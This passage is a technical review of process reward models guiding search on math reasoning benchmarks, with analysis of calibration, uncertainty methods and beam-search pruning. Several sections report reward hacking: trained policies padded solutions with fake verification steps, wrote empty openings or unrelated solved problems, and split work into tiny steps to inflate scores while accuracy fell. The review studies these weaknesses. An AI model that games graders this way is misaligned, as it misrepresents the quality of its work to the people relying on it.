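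Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of one problem set, the science and mathematics questions in MMLU_STEM. It got 31.7% of them right, while best-of-8 got 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. This implementation completed each new partial solution and used only the PRM's scores for finished solutions. Its results therefore fit Cinquin and colleagues' explanation that scores for unfinished solutions are less reliable and that most tree searches depend on them more than best-of-N does.

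One study measured the correlation between process reward model (PRM) scores and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The study attributes the drop to the PRM's poor ability to assign credit to individual steps.

The drop doesn't prove that the PRM judges early steps badly. If its score were exactly equal to the value V of every prefix, its correlation with the outcome Y (1 if the answer is right, 0 otherwise) would be

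correlation = sd(V) / sd(Y)

where sd is the standard deviation. Early prefixes have had less time to go right or wrong, so their values vary less, and even a perfect PRM would have a lower correlation there. The comparison also mixes different problems. The average solution had 9.7 steps, so only longer than average solutions contain a prefix ten steps from the end, and these presumably belong to harder problems. A better test would compare the scores with the success rate of rollouts from the same prefixes.

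The evidence on unfamiliar problems is stronger but uneven. The correlation between last-step scores and correctness averaged 0.63 across MATH (0.71) and GSM8K (0.56), compared with 0.47 across the 21 unfamiliar sets, but six of the unfamiliar sets had a higher correlation than GSM8K. The lowest correlation was 0.14, on CARP_EN, but it did little harm because coverage there was only 1.4 points above best-of-8 accuracy.

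Correlations over a whole problem set can also overstate how well a PRM guides search. Higher scores on easy problems can raise the correlation without helping the PRM choose between two solutions to the same problem. In these experiments, the minimum step score correlated with correctness slightly better than the last-step score did, but selecting solutions by the minimum score was no more accurate.

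### When the policy and the PRM don't match

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma et al., 2026) measured uncertainty during beam search. It paired two policies, Llemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B, with two PRMs, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Each pair ran ten times on the same 50 MATH-500 problems with a beam width of four.

One study estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same prefix several times with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The variance of the scores approximates how much equally good networks would disagree. Variance was much higher, and accuracy lower, when the policy's text differed from the PRM's training solutions. The experiment covered only four pairs of policy and PRM, so it can't separate the effect of this mismatch from differences in model quality.

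In one example from a search on MATH, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. Across dropout passes, the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one (standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03). If the scores were independent and normally distributed around 0.85 and 0.76, a single pass would rank the correct step first only about 31% of the time. Song and colleagues call the wrong step out-of-distribution (OOD), but the same policy wrote both steps for the same problem, and the high variance is the main evidence that one of them was unfamiliar to the PRM.

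### What the linear-loss result proves

Song and colleagues also model how such mistakes add up over T steps. Let ε be the chance that the candidates at a step include an OOD prefix, ρ the minimum chance that the search then makes a wrong choice, and Δ the minimum loss in final success probability from each wrong choice. Then

expected accuracy ≤ R*(h₀) − T · ε · ρ · Δ

where R*(h₀) is the success probability at the start. For ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, a ten-step solution loses at least 6 percentage points.

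The inequality makes sense only if R*(h₀) is the success probability of a search that always chooses the best candidate. If it were the policy's unaided success rate, the inequality would rule out any benefit from search, even with a perfect PRM. The linear loss follows almost directly from the assumptions, which include a loss of at least ε · ρ · Δ at each step.

The loss grows linearly with the number of steps, not with the search budget. Song and colleagues hold ε fixed, but it would probably rise with the number of candidates. Whether the loss would also rise depends on ρ, because a larger pool also contains more good candidates that could outscore the out-of-distribution ones.

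A companion result gives a smaller upper bound on the loss for a search that accounts for uncertainty. At step t, this search scores each candidate with K dropout versions of the PRM, averages the scores and adds an optimism bonus of √(2 ln t / K). If K grows in proportion to t, the total loss grows no faster than ε√(T ln T).

The guarantee assumes that the scores are unbiased, meaning that their average over all versions of the network equals the true value. It therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous errors, those that the passes share, because averaging more passes can't correct them. Extra passes also don't change the epistemic uncertainty, because they add no training data.

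The bonus doesn't affect which candidate is chosen either, because all candidates at a given step have the same t and K and so receive the same bonus. The improvement in the guarantee comes entirely from averaging scores that are assumed to be right on average.

The guarantee is also too weak to be useful for solutions of ordinary length. With K = t, its bound on the loss in success probability at a step when an OOD prefix is present, 2√(2 ln t / t), exceeds 1 from step 2 to step 26. The loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee doesn't constrain those steps unless K is much larger.

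### Uncertainty-aware tree search

The search method of Song and colleagues spends part of the budget on scoring doubtful prefixes again. The version with fixed settings repeats four operations:

1. The PRM scores every candidate prefix seven times with dropout, which gives an average and a spread.
2. The search labels prefixes with a large spread as uncertain.
3. An uncertain prefix gets further scoring passes if its average plus 0.3 times the optimism bonus comes within 0.04 of the best average among the other prefixes, or exceeds it.
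4. The search divides the next continuations among all prefixes in proportion to e^(average/0.2).

In this procedure, the bonus does affect which prefixes the search considers again, because the search adds it only to uncertain prefixes before comparing them with the others. The number of continuations each prefix gets, however, depends only on the averages. If 0.85 and 0.76 are also the averages in the example with the calculation error, the wrong step still gets 61% of the continuations shared between the two. The correct step gets 39%, so it survives, whereas a search that kept only the top prefix would have discarded it. Song and colleagues took this proportional division from an earlier method called REBASE, which ignores uncertainty.

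A second version uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search. It trains on MATH problems, with a reward for correct answers and a small penalty for computation. The policy and the PRM stay fixed.

The comparisons account for the extra scoring time. Writing one step took 571 milliseconds and one PRM pass took 32, so seven passes take about 40% as long as writing a step. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 over five policies and seven budgets from 4 to 256 candidates.

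| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | Uncertainty-aware, fixed | Uncertainty-aware, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 61.4% | 57.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Skywork | 65.0% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 65.7% | 68.8% | 73.7% | 75.6% |

Beam search did worse than best-of-N with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and better with the other two. The policies were the same with all three PRMs, so the difference came from the PRM. This is consistent with distribution shift, since *Math-Shepherd*'s training solutions came from older models, but a less accurate PRM could produce the same pattern.

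Averaged over all 15 pairs, the trained version reached 72.4%, compared with 68.8% for DORA, the strongest competing method, which spreads the budget over different lines of reasoning. (The paper's text gives 73.7% for the trained version, but the results in its table average 72.4%.)

When Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by 2.1 points for Qwen's policy with Qwen's PRM, 4.3 points for the same policy with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, and 6.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The losses are largest for the least closely matched pairs, which is expected if uncertainty estimates help with unfamiliar text. However, the reduced version also scores each prefix only once, so averaging seven noisy scores could account for some of the benefit even if the search never used their spread. A control that used seven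 passes but didn't treat uncertain prefixes differently would separate the two effects.

### Optimism or pessimism

In the example with the calculation error, subtracting one standard deviation from each score would have ranked the correct step above the wrong one, 0.73 to 0.67. Adding one standard deviation instead would have widened the wrong step's lead, to 1.03 against 0.79.

Optimism about uncertain options makes sense when trying one reveals its true reward, as when a gambler plays an unfamiliar slot machine. Extending an uncertain prefix only produces more text for the same PRM to score, so a scoring error can persist to the end. The extension may still be informative if later scores are more reliable than early ones.

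Song and colleagues also give an example that supports optimism, in which a correct step with unconventional wording got a low score and a high variance. Pessimism would have made the search even more likely to delete it. The best approach may therefore depend on whether the search is choosing among the highest scorers or deciding what to delete. Selecting prefixes by score tends to favour overrated ones, so a penalty for uncertainty is reasonable among the highest scorers. When deciding what to delete, it may be worth keeping an uncertain prefix until the next few steps make it easier to judge.

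### What BetaPRM's learned reliability adds

Monte Carlo dropout needs several forward passes, and its variance estimate depends on the dropout rate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents BetaPRM, which gives a score and a reliability estimate in a single pass.

A standard PRM trained on soft labels treats the share of successful rollouts, K out of N, as the prefix's true value. BetaPRM instead predicts a beta distribution over possible values, with mean μ and concentration κ, and training maximises the probability of the observed count. A higher κ means a narrower distribution. An extra penalty discourages high κ where μ is far from K/N. The uncertainty of a score is then

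σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For μ = 0.8, σ is 0.20 when κ = 3 and 0.05 when κ = 63. Two prefixes with the same score can therefore differ in reliability, and this difference can't be calculated from the score alone.

Li and colleagues use this estimate pessimistically. They average the step scores and subtract a penalty for each step with high σ. They tested this on four math and science benchmarks, several of which include images, with 16 solutions per problem from InternVL2.5-8B. BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over standard PRMs built on the same four base models. The comparison changes both the training loss and the selection rule, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the reliability estimate.

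BetaPRM can also guide how a search allocates its compute budget. The search stops when the best solution's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds every rival's score plus that rival's own margin. Otherwise, it cuts a strong rival off at a weak or uncertain step and generates new continuations from there. This reduced generated text by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

Without early stopping, the same procedure was less accurate on MathVerse than using 16 independent solutions. Accuracy fell from 44.5% to 43.0% with one BetaPRM and from 45.7% to 44.3% with another. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional candidates distracted an imperfect scorer. The drop would also be expected if the PRM scores prefixes it selected less accurately than independent samples, though having less varied candidates could have the same effect.

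BetaPRM's κ is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish between two kinds of prefix, one with a value of 0.9 and the other with a value of 0.1. Training will produce a mean near 0.5 and a low κ, because the counts vary widely. More examples of the same kind won't raise κ unless the PRM learns to tell the two apart. On an unfamiliar prefix, κ is itself a prediction outside the training data. The training loss doesn't force it to be low there, so BetaPRM can be wrong about both the value and its reliability. The experiments tested selection among finished solutions rather than beam search, so they don't show how reliable κ would be under repeated selection.

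### Does the drift grow with the search budget?

A literature review found no study that measures whether larger searches lead to prefixes less familiar to the PRM. The claim that they do is an inference from the way selection works and from evidence that PRMs do worse on unfamiliar inputs. That evidence comes from changing the policy or the problems.

Song and colleagues come closest, but they measured score variance at only one beam width. Cinquin and colleagues increased the number of candidates per step in greedy search from 6 to 20. Accuracy stayed about the same, and they did not report whether the chosen prefixes became less like the scorer's training data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four prefixes per round and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so selection became stricter as the number of continuations grew. Accuracy was markedly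 less stable across these settings for one of its PRMs, which was trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels, than for the others. Some scorers may therefore work better than others under stricter selection, but accuracy alone can't show that drift is the reason.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) estimates uncertainty at every step of a beam search and uses it to prune prefixes and allocate continuations. It rescales the estimates at each step so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled values help compare candidates within a step, but they can't show whether uncertainty rises from one step to the next or from one budget to another.

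KL calculations don't answer the question either, because a PRM may have trained on exactly the unusual solutions that the search selects.

A direct test would run one policy and one PRM at several budgets and compare the surviving prefixes with independently sampled ones from the same problems and depths. For both groups, researchers would record the PRM's epistemic uncertainty and its error relative to the success rate of fresh rollouts. If strict selection causes the drift, uncertainty and error should rise more when the search keeps 4 of 64 prefixes than when it keeps 4 of 16, and much more than when it keeps 16 of 64.

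## Which wrong steps receive high scores

Unfamiliar text accounts for only some undeserved high scores. Others come from the labels used to train the PRM or from the rule that combines its step scores, and these can occur on problems much like the training data. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search in which one step required 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4, which no numbers satisfy. The PRM scored the step 0.973, and the search ended with a wrong answer.

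A PRM can make this mistake even if fluent writing does not itself raise its scores. If the PRM doesn't detect the contradiction, this step looks like any other statement of bounds. Most of those are correct, so their average label is close to 1, and so is the score. A well-written wrong step resembles a larger number of correct steps than a badly written one does.

### Wrong steps that still lead to the answer

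A PRM trained on rollout labels may score a wrong step highly even if it could have learned to spot the error. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs from one base model on three kinds of labels: rollout labels, labels from a language model acting as judge, and human labels from PRM800K. The first two kinds covered the same 860,000 solutions. The rollout labels were hard labels from eight continuations per step.

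The PRMs were tested on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 accuracy across seven sets of problems. In ProcessBench, a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
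| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the three PRMs, the one trained on rollout labels was the worst at finding errors but the best at picking answers. However, the best-of-8 results span only 1 point, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-8 counts these as correct, so a PRM that gives them low scores loses accuracy. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels found the error in 19 of them, and one trained from the same base model on PRM800K found it in 174.

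A wrong step does little harm to accuracy if the policy usually recovers from it. But a label that requires only one success out of eight hardly separates usual recovery from occasional recovery. A perfectly trained PRM would score a prefix at 0.94 if the policy succeeds from it 30% of the time, and at over 0.99 if the policy succeeds 90% of the time. These scores differ by only about 0.06, so a small scoring error can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got better results on both of their tests with this lenient rule than with stricter thresholds. Neither test involves choosing among unfinished prefixes, where separating usual from occasional recovery should matter most.

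Rollouts can also label a correct step as wrong. On a hard problem, all eight continuations from the step may fail, and it then gets the label 0. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels recognised 54% of the error-free solutions, compared with 95% for the one trained on judge labels.

To reduce both kinds of error, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions, about 40% of the total, in which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on these solutions, found the error in 290 of the 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps, so filtering makes undeserved high scores less common but does not eliminate them.

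They also looked at which step in a solution gets the lowest score. For four other PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which they take as a sign that these PRMs mainly judge the answer. If so, the scores of earlier steps do little to guide a search. Part of this pattern is normal for value estimates, however, because a solution that ends up wrong could often still have succeeded until it gave its answer.

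### Steps with nothing in them to be wrong

A PRM trained to detect errors can give a high score to a step that makes no claims, because the step contains no errors to detect. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero.

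A PRM that estimates value should be less vulnerable. The value of a prefix is the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy writes them. A remark that doesn't affect what the policy does next leaves the value unchanged, so it scores the same as the average candidate. In this invented example, the prefix has a value of 0.60, and both PRMs are as accurate as their labels allow.

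| Candidate step | Estimated value | Estimated chance that the step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Sets up a wrong equation | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "Let's work through this carefully." | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Ranking steps by correctness rather than value can put an empty step ahead of a useful one. Beam search makes this worse because, as *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out, it compares different lines of reasoning as well as continuations of the same prefix. A line that keeps postponing the work can therefore push one that has attempted something difficult out of the beam.

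*Stop Summation* (2025) describes similar failures in policies trained on PRM scores. Some wrote plans and reflections without solving the problem. Others replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or gave an empty response. The paper attributes these failures to the PRM scoring each step from left to right, without information about whether anything follows. A polite opening may well deserve a high score as a prefix, since a correct solution could still follow, but the score is undeserved if someone treats it as the score of a finished solution.

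Very short solutions can also score well because they have fewer steps that could receive a low score. Suppose a PRM wrongly scores 5% of correct steps below 0.5. A correct two-step solution then avoids such a score 90% of the time and a correct ten-step solution only 60% of the time, so taking the minimum step score favours the shorter one. The training algorithm can also favour short solutions, independently of the PRM. In *Stop Summation*, one-step answers appeared when the algorithm subtracted a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. But Snell and colleagues saw both very short and repetitive solutions in beam search, which has no such baseline.

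### Correct steps for a different question

A step can be valid but irrelevant to the problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy learned to attempt the given problem, fail, and then append a different problem and its correct solution. A reward model that scored the response as a whole gave it 1.0.

Tiwari and colleagues tested for this and other weaknesses by editing existing solutions or their questions and measuring how the score changed. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of success. They scored each solution by its lowest step score for Qwen and its last step score for Skywork.

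| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen's PRM lowers its score sharply when a solution uses 3 miles where the question gives 8, but much less when the question is about something else entirely, and hardly at all when there is no question. It may compare the numbers in the two texts without checking whether the solution addresses the question. Training does little to teach that check, because developers sample each solution for the question it appears with, so wildly mismatched pairs are rare.

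The paper describes the unrelated-question test differently. It reports that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises mismatches, most often by about 0.8, and that Qwen's mostly doesn't. A typical drop of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.20, so the comparison between the two PRMs on this test is uncertain.

Skywork's scores change little when an edit adds an unjustified assumption, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. One edit adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. If the answer is still right, the chance of success has hardly changed. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose scores drop by averages of 0.85 and 0.78 on edits that leave the writing just as fluent.

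### Padding that hides a low score

Extra steps can raise the score of a solution if the scoring rule averages over steps. Adding m steps with an average score of ū to k steps with an average of r̄ changes the mean by

m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

A correct solution with step scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80 has a mean of 0.80. Changing its last step to a wrong answer that scores 0.40 lowers the mean to 0.67. Adding three steps that supposedly check the result, each scoring 0.98, raises the mean to 0.82, so the wrong solution has a higher mean than the correct one. Its minimum step score stays at 0.40, because adding steps cannot raise a minimum.

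Two studies of the same Qwen PRM seem to disagree, probably because they combine step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score and found that wordier steps made almost no difference. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from added steps, and its analysis treats a solution's score as the average over its steps. The study applied three edits that should leave correctness unchanged to 4,687 solutions, about half of which already contained a deliberately inserted error. The table shows how often each edit raised the score by more than 10%.

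| PRM | Steps added that repeat earlier ones | Steps reordered | Words such as "clearly" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

Confident wording had the smallest effect for four of the five PRMs. RLHFlow's low rates are little reason to prefer it, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness before any edit. The threshold is relative, so a score that starts at 0.10 counts as inflated once it passes 0.11, while one that starts at 0.95 can never count. These rates therefore don't show how often an edit would change which solution a search selects.

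The correlation between score and correctness is more informative here. For the *Math-Shepherd* PRM it was 0.381, and reordering the steps lowered it by 0.152. Repeating steps lowered it by 0.128 even though the average score fell slightly, so a PRM can get worse at ranking solutions without inflating scores overall. Some of the reordering effect may be legitimate, because reordering can make a solution invalid. Annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but others may remain among those nobody checked. The edits were fixed in advance, so the study can't show what an optimiser that adapts to the scorer would find.

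*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) searched for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. The method sorts edits by type and size into a grid of 25 cells and keeps the most successful edit in each cell, so that it finds different weaknesses instead of many versions of one. The study tried 45 edits on each of 107 GSM8K solutions, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score the steps. When a solution's score was the mean of its step scores, 44 edits succeeded, and the largest gain was 0.294. When it was the minimum, only one edit succeeded.

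The successful edits raised scores by adding padding. In a control, Shihab and Afrin replaced the misleading "verification" steps with empty filler or a restatement of the goal, and again changed the final number to make the answer wrong. All 47 successes in the control came from these two kinds of padding, and none from edits that only corrupted the solution. Most gains were small, however. At least one edit raised the score for 17% of the problems, but by more than 0.1 for only 4%.

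The minimum rule did less well on MATH-500, where 19 edits succeeded against it, though none gained more than 0.020. It also can't protect against a PRM that gives every wrong step a high score. The last-step rule gives even less protection than the mean, because a single well-scored closing sentence determines the score of the whole solution. A policy can exploit an average by splitting its work into more steps, as well as by adding padding. In *ScalePRM*, where the average over steps made up 40% of the reward, policies split simple operations into many tiny steps, and the reward model found only a few of the errors in the resulting long solutions.

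Testing many kinds of edit can't establish that a PRM is safe. In a simulation where Shihab and Afrin knew the severity of every weakness, repairing 96% of the cells in their grid still left one with 62% of the original maximum severity. A failed search within a cell doesn't prove that the cell has no weakness, and 25 cells cover very little of what a policy might write. On real PRMs, random edits worked about as well as their method with the same budget, so the grid is mainly useful as a record of what someone has tested.

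### What a frozen policy is likely to write

Several of these examples come from policies that researchers trained to raise the score. They show what a PRM rewards, but not how often a frozen policy would write it. If a frozen policy replies "Thank you." to a mathematics problem once in a million attempts, the chance that a search with 160 candidate steps includes that reply is about 0.016%. But if 30% of the policy's first steps are empty openings, the chance that 16 candidates include at least one is 99.7%. Empty openings and unnecessary restatements are therefore a more realistic danger in search than unrelated replies such as thanks or birthday greetings.

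The same caution applies to the other policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained, using scores from a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, its PRM score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy was also small and solved almost none of these problems at the start, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and the result shows only that the score rose without a matching improvement.

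Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by rewording its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained policy, but rewording reduced the trained policy's score to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style. The other 57% survived rewording, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

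Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered their scores by only 0.02 with the larger Skywork PRM. The difference in the PRMs' sizes may explain part of the contrast, but the contrast would also be expected if training had found the particular phrasings that the PRM overrates. A PRM can therefore pass a rewording test on ordinary solutions and still have a weakness that matters under strong selection. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text irrelevant to the argument can raise the scores some PRMs give to flawed solutions.

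Song, Song and colleagues give a more direct estimate for search with frozen policies. In their experiments, 49.5% of the wrong results involved a wrong step with a high score. Their examples raise doubts about the labelling, though, because both solutions presented in the appendix as cases of reward hacking are correct as printed. In one of them, the roots of 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a = 0 have base-2 logarithms that add up to 5. The product of the roots is −a/8 and must equal 2⁵ = 32, so the solution's answer, a = −256, is correct. Song, Song and colleagues criticise the solution for a sign error that it doesn't contain.

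### Correcting the score from inside the PRM

Causal Reward Adjustment, the method that Song, Song and colleagues propose, tries to find the internal features that inflate scores and to remove their influence. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, with only some of them active at a time. The method has three stages:

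1. It trains an autoencoder for each layer of the PRM on activations from 18,000 solutions.
2. It compares wrong steps that received high scores with all other steps, and selects the features whose average activation differs clearly between the two groups (a t-statistic above 4 or below −4).
3. When the search needs a score, it sets the selected features to a range of values in turn, lets the PRM score each version, and averages the results according to how common each value is.

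The adjusted score is

R_adj(x) = Σ_z R(x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where x is the reasoning so far, Z is the activation of the selected feature and P(Z = z) is the share of steps with that activation. Suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps. A wrong step that has it scores 0.90 and would score 0.60 without it, so its adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66. A correct step that lacks the feature scores 0.70 and would score 0.95 with it, so its adjusted score is 0.75. The correct step was behind by 0.20 and is now ahead by 0.09.

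Song, Song and colleagues tested the method in beam search with three policies and two PRMs, keeping four prefixes per round. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The paper gives no error bars, but accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The averages were almost the same when the search kept two prefixes, so the results don't show whether the correction becomes more useful as the budget grows.

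Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of the overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of other steps, while adjusting randomly chosen features had very little effect. This is good evidence that the selected features affect the score, but weaker evidence that they caused the search's errors. A change of 0.04 can reverse only close decisions, and the results for random features include changes in score but not in accuracy. Many random features may also have little influence on the score. A stronger control would adjust features that affect the score just as much but have no connection with wrong steps, and compare search accuracy.

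The method's feature selection adds to the doubt. The comparison group contains all low-scoring steps, so the method can also select features that raise scores for good reasons. Comparing overrated wrong steps with correct steps that have equally high scores would avoid this. Even a small difference can also pass the threshold if there is enough data. With 1,000 overrated steps and 9,000 others, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of 4. In the only layer for which the paper reports the number, about 3,600 features were active at once, so a single feature may not correspond to a recognisable pattern such as a stock phrase.

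Song and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to annotators or automatic labelling procedures that favour certain styles. Annotators' taste can't explain the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's inflated scores, because its labels come from rollouts and final answers. Yet the correction raised its accuracy on MATH by 3.3 to 3.6 points, more than the 2.0 to 2.5 points for Qwen's PRM. The correction may therefore work by reducing errors that have little to do with style, including those introduced by the rollout labels.

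## Why pruning unfinished solutions compounds scoring errors

Best-of-N selects only among finished solutions, so a correct solution has to survive one selection. Beam search permanently discards low-scoring prefixes after every step, so a correct line of reasoning has to survive every round. A single score that is too low can eliminate it, even if the PRM would have scored the finished solution correctly.

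### Surviving ten rounds

Suppose a search holds one correct prefix and keeps it with probability 0.95 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The prefix survives five rounds with probability 0.77, ten with probability 0.60 and twenty with probability 0.36. To survive ten rounds with probability 0.95, it would need a survival probability of 0.995 per round. Early on, this decline is close to the linear loss that Song and colleagues derive.

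Despite this risk, beam search can outperform best-of-n because it continues each surviving prefix several times. Suppose the policy writes a correct next step 70% of the time. A ten-step solution is then correct 2.8% of the time, and a pool of 16 contains a correct one 37% of the time. If the PRM selects a correct solution from such a pool 95% of the time, best-of-16 succeeds 35% of the time. A beam search that writes four continuations of each of four prefixes generates about the same amount of text. At least one of four continuations of a correct prefix is correct 99% of the time, so if a correct prefix survives each round of pruning 95% of the time, the search finishes a correct solution 55% of the time. If both 95% rates drop to 90%, the methods perform about equally, with best-of-16 succeeding 33% of the time and beam search 32%. Below 90%, best-of-16 does better because the repeated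 pruning losses outweigh the benefit of extra continuations.

A wider beam can hold several correct prefixes. If the search loses each of two correct prefixes 5% of the time, independently, it loses both in only 0.25% of rounds. If the beam is back to two correct prefixes before each new round, it still holds at least one after ten rounds 97.5% of the time. But correct prefixes in the same beam often use the same approach, and the PRM may score all of them too low for the same reason. If such shared errors account for half of the 5% risk, they remove every correct prefix in 2.5% of rounds, and the chance that any survives ten rounds is at most 78%, however wide the beam is.

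Correlation between rounds makes correct prefixes more likely to survive to the end. Suppose the survival rate per round is 1.00 on half of the problems and 0.90 on the other half. The average is still 0.95, but the average chance of surviving ten rounds rises from 60% to 67%. In the extreme case, the PRM underrates 5% of approaches from the first step and scores all the others reliably, so 95% of correct prefixes survive to the end.

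### How a wide beam ends up with one idea

Each prefix in a beam extends one of the first steps that the policy generated. Once the search has pruned every prefix that begins with a particular first step, that step cannot return, so the number of different first steps in the beam can fall but never rise.

Beam search can end up keeping only candidates that share the same first step, even if the scores are pure noise. The table gives the chance of this for a search that generates 16 candidates per round and keeps four at random.

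| Rounds of selection | All survivors share one first step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 76% |

Real scores usually speed this up, because prefixes that share most of their text tend to get similar scores. If a prefix's score depended only on its first step, the four continuations of the best first step would fill the beam in the second round. Keeping 16 of 64 candidates would delay this by only one round, and each further round of delay would require a beam four times as wide.

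Concentrating the search on one first step does no harm if that step is right, but if it is wrong, nearly all the finished solutions contain the same error, and a weighted vote counts that error many times. Even with a beam width of 16, the solutions may differ little except in how they end.

### Failures with an exact value function

Better scores would not prevent every failure of this kind. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct a task on which beam search fails even though every prefix's score equals its exact value. A solution is a string of binary digits, and the policy writes 0 and 1 equally often. With 20 digits, the rewards are as follows:

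- A string that starts with 1 earns 1/512, whatever comes next.
- A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0.
- Any other string earns nothing.

The value of a prefix here is the average reward the policy would earn from it. This is 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a first digit of 0. The next nine digits don't change these values, so every prefix that starts with 1 scores twice as high as every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth digit, 512 prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam up to that width. Every prefix the beam keeps then has the wrong first digit, and the search returns a string with a reward of 1/512. For strings of length H, beam search fails at every width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), so the width it needs grows exponentially with H. In contrast, sampling strings in proportion to the policy's probability times the reward would earn the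 full reward a third of the time.

The construction depends on partial credit. If every answer is either right or wrong and the search can try every possible next step, an exact value function is enough even for a beam of one. The value of a prefix is the average of the values of its next steps, so the best next step has a value at least as high as the prefix's. The value therefore never falls during the search, and a finished solution whose value is above zero must be correct.

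Real searches try only a few next steps, which brings the problem back. Suppose approach A takes ten steps, each of which the policy gets right half the time, while approach B takes a single step that the policy gets right once in 500 attempts. Their exact values are 1/1,024 and 1/500, so the search prefers B. But with four continuations per step and one prefix kept, the search would complete A 52% of the time and B only 0.8% of the time, whichever approach it pursued. The values are accurate for the policy working without search, but they are a poor guide to which approach the search can complete.

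None of these failures is reward hacking, because no score is too high. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search would find the best string at any beam width if the scorer used the best reachable reward rather than the average. Such a scorer is harder to train, since rollouts estimate averages. Hard labels partly approximate it, because they need only one success among several rollouts.

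### A sampler that can step back

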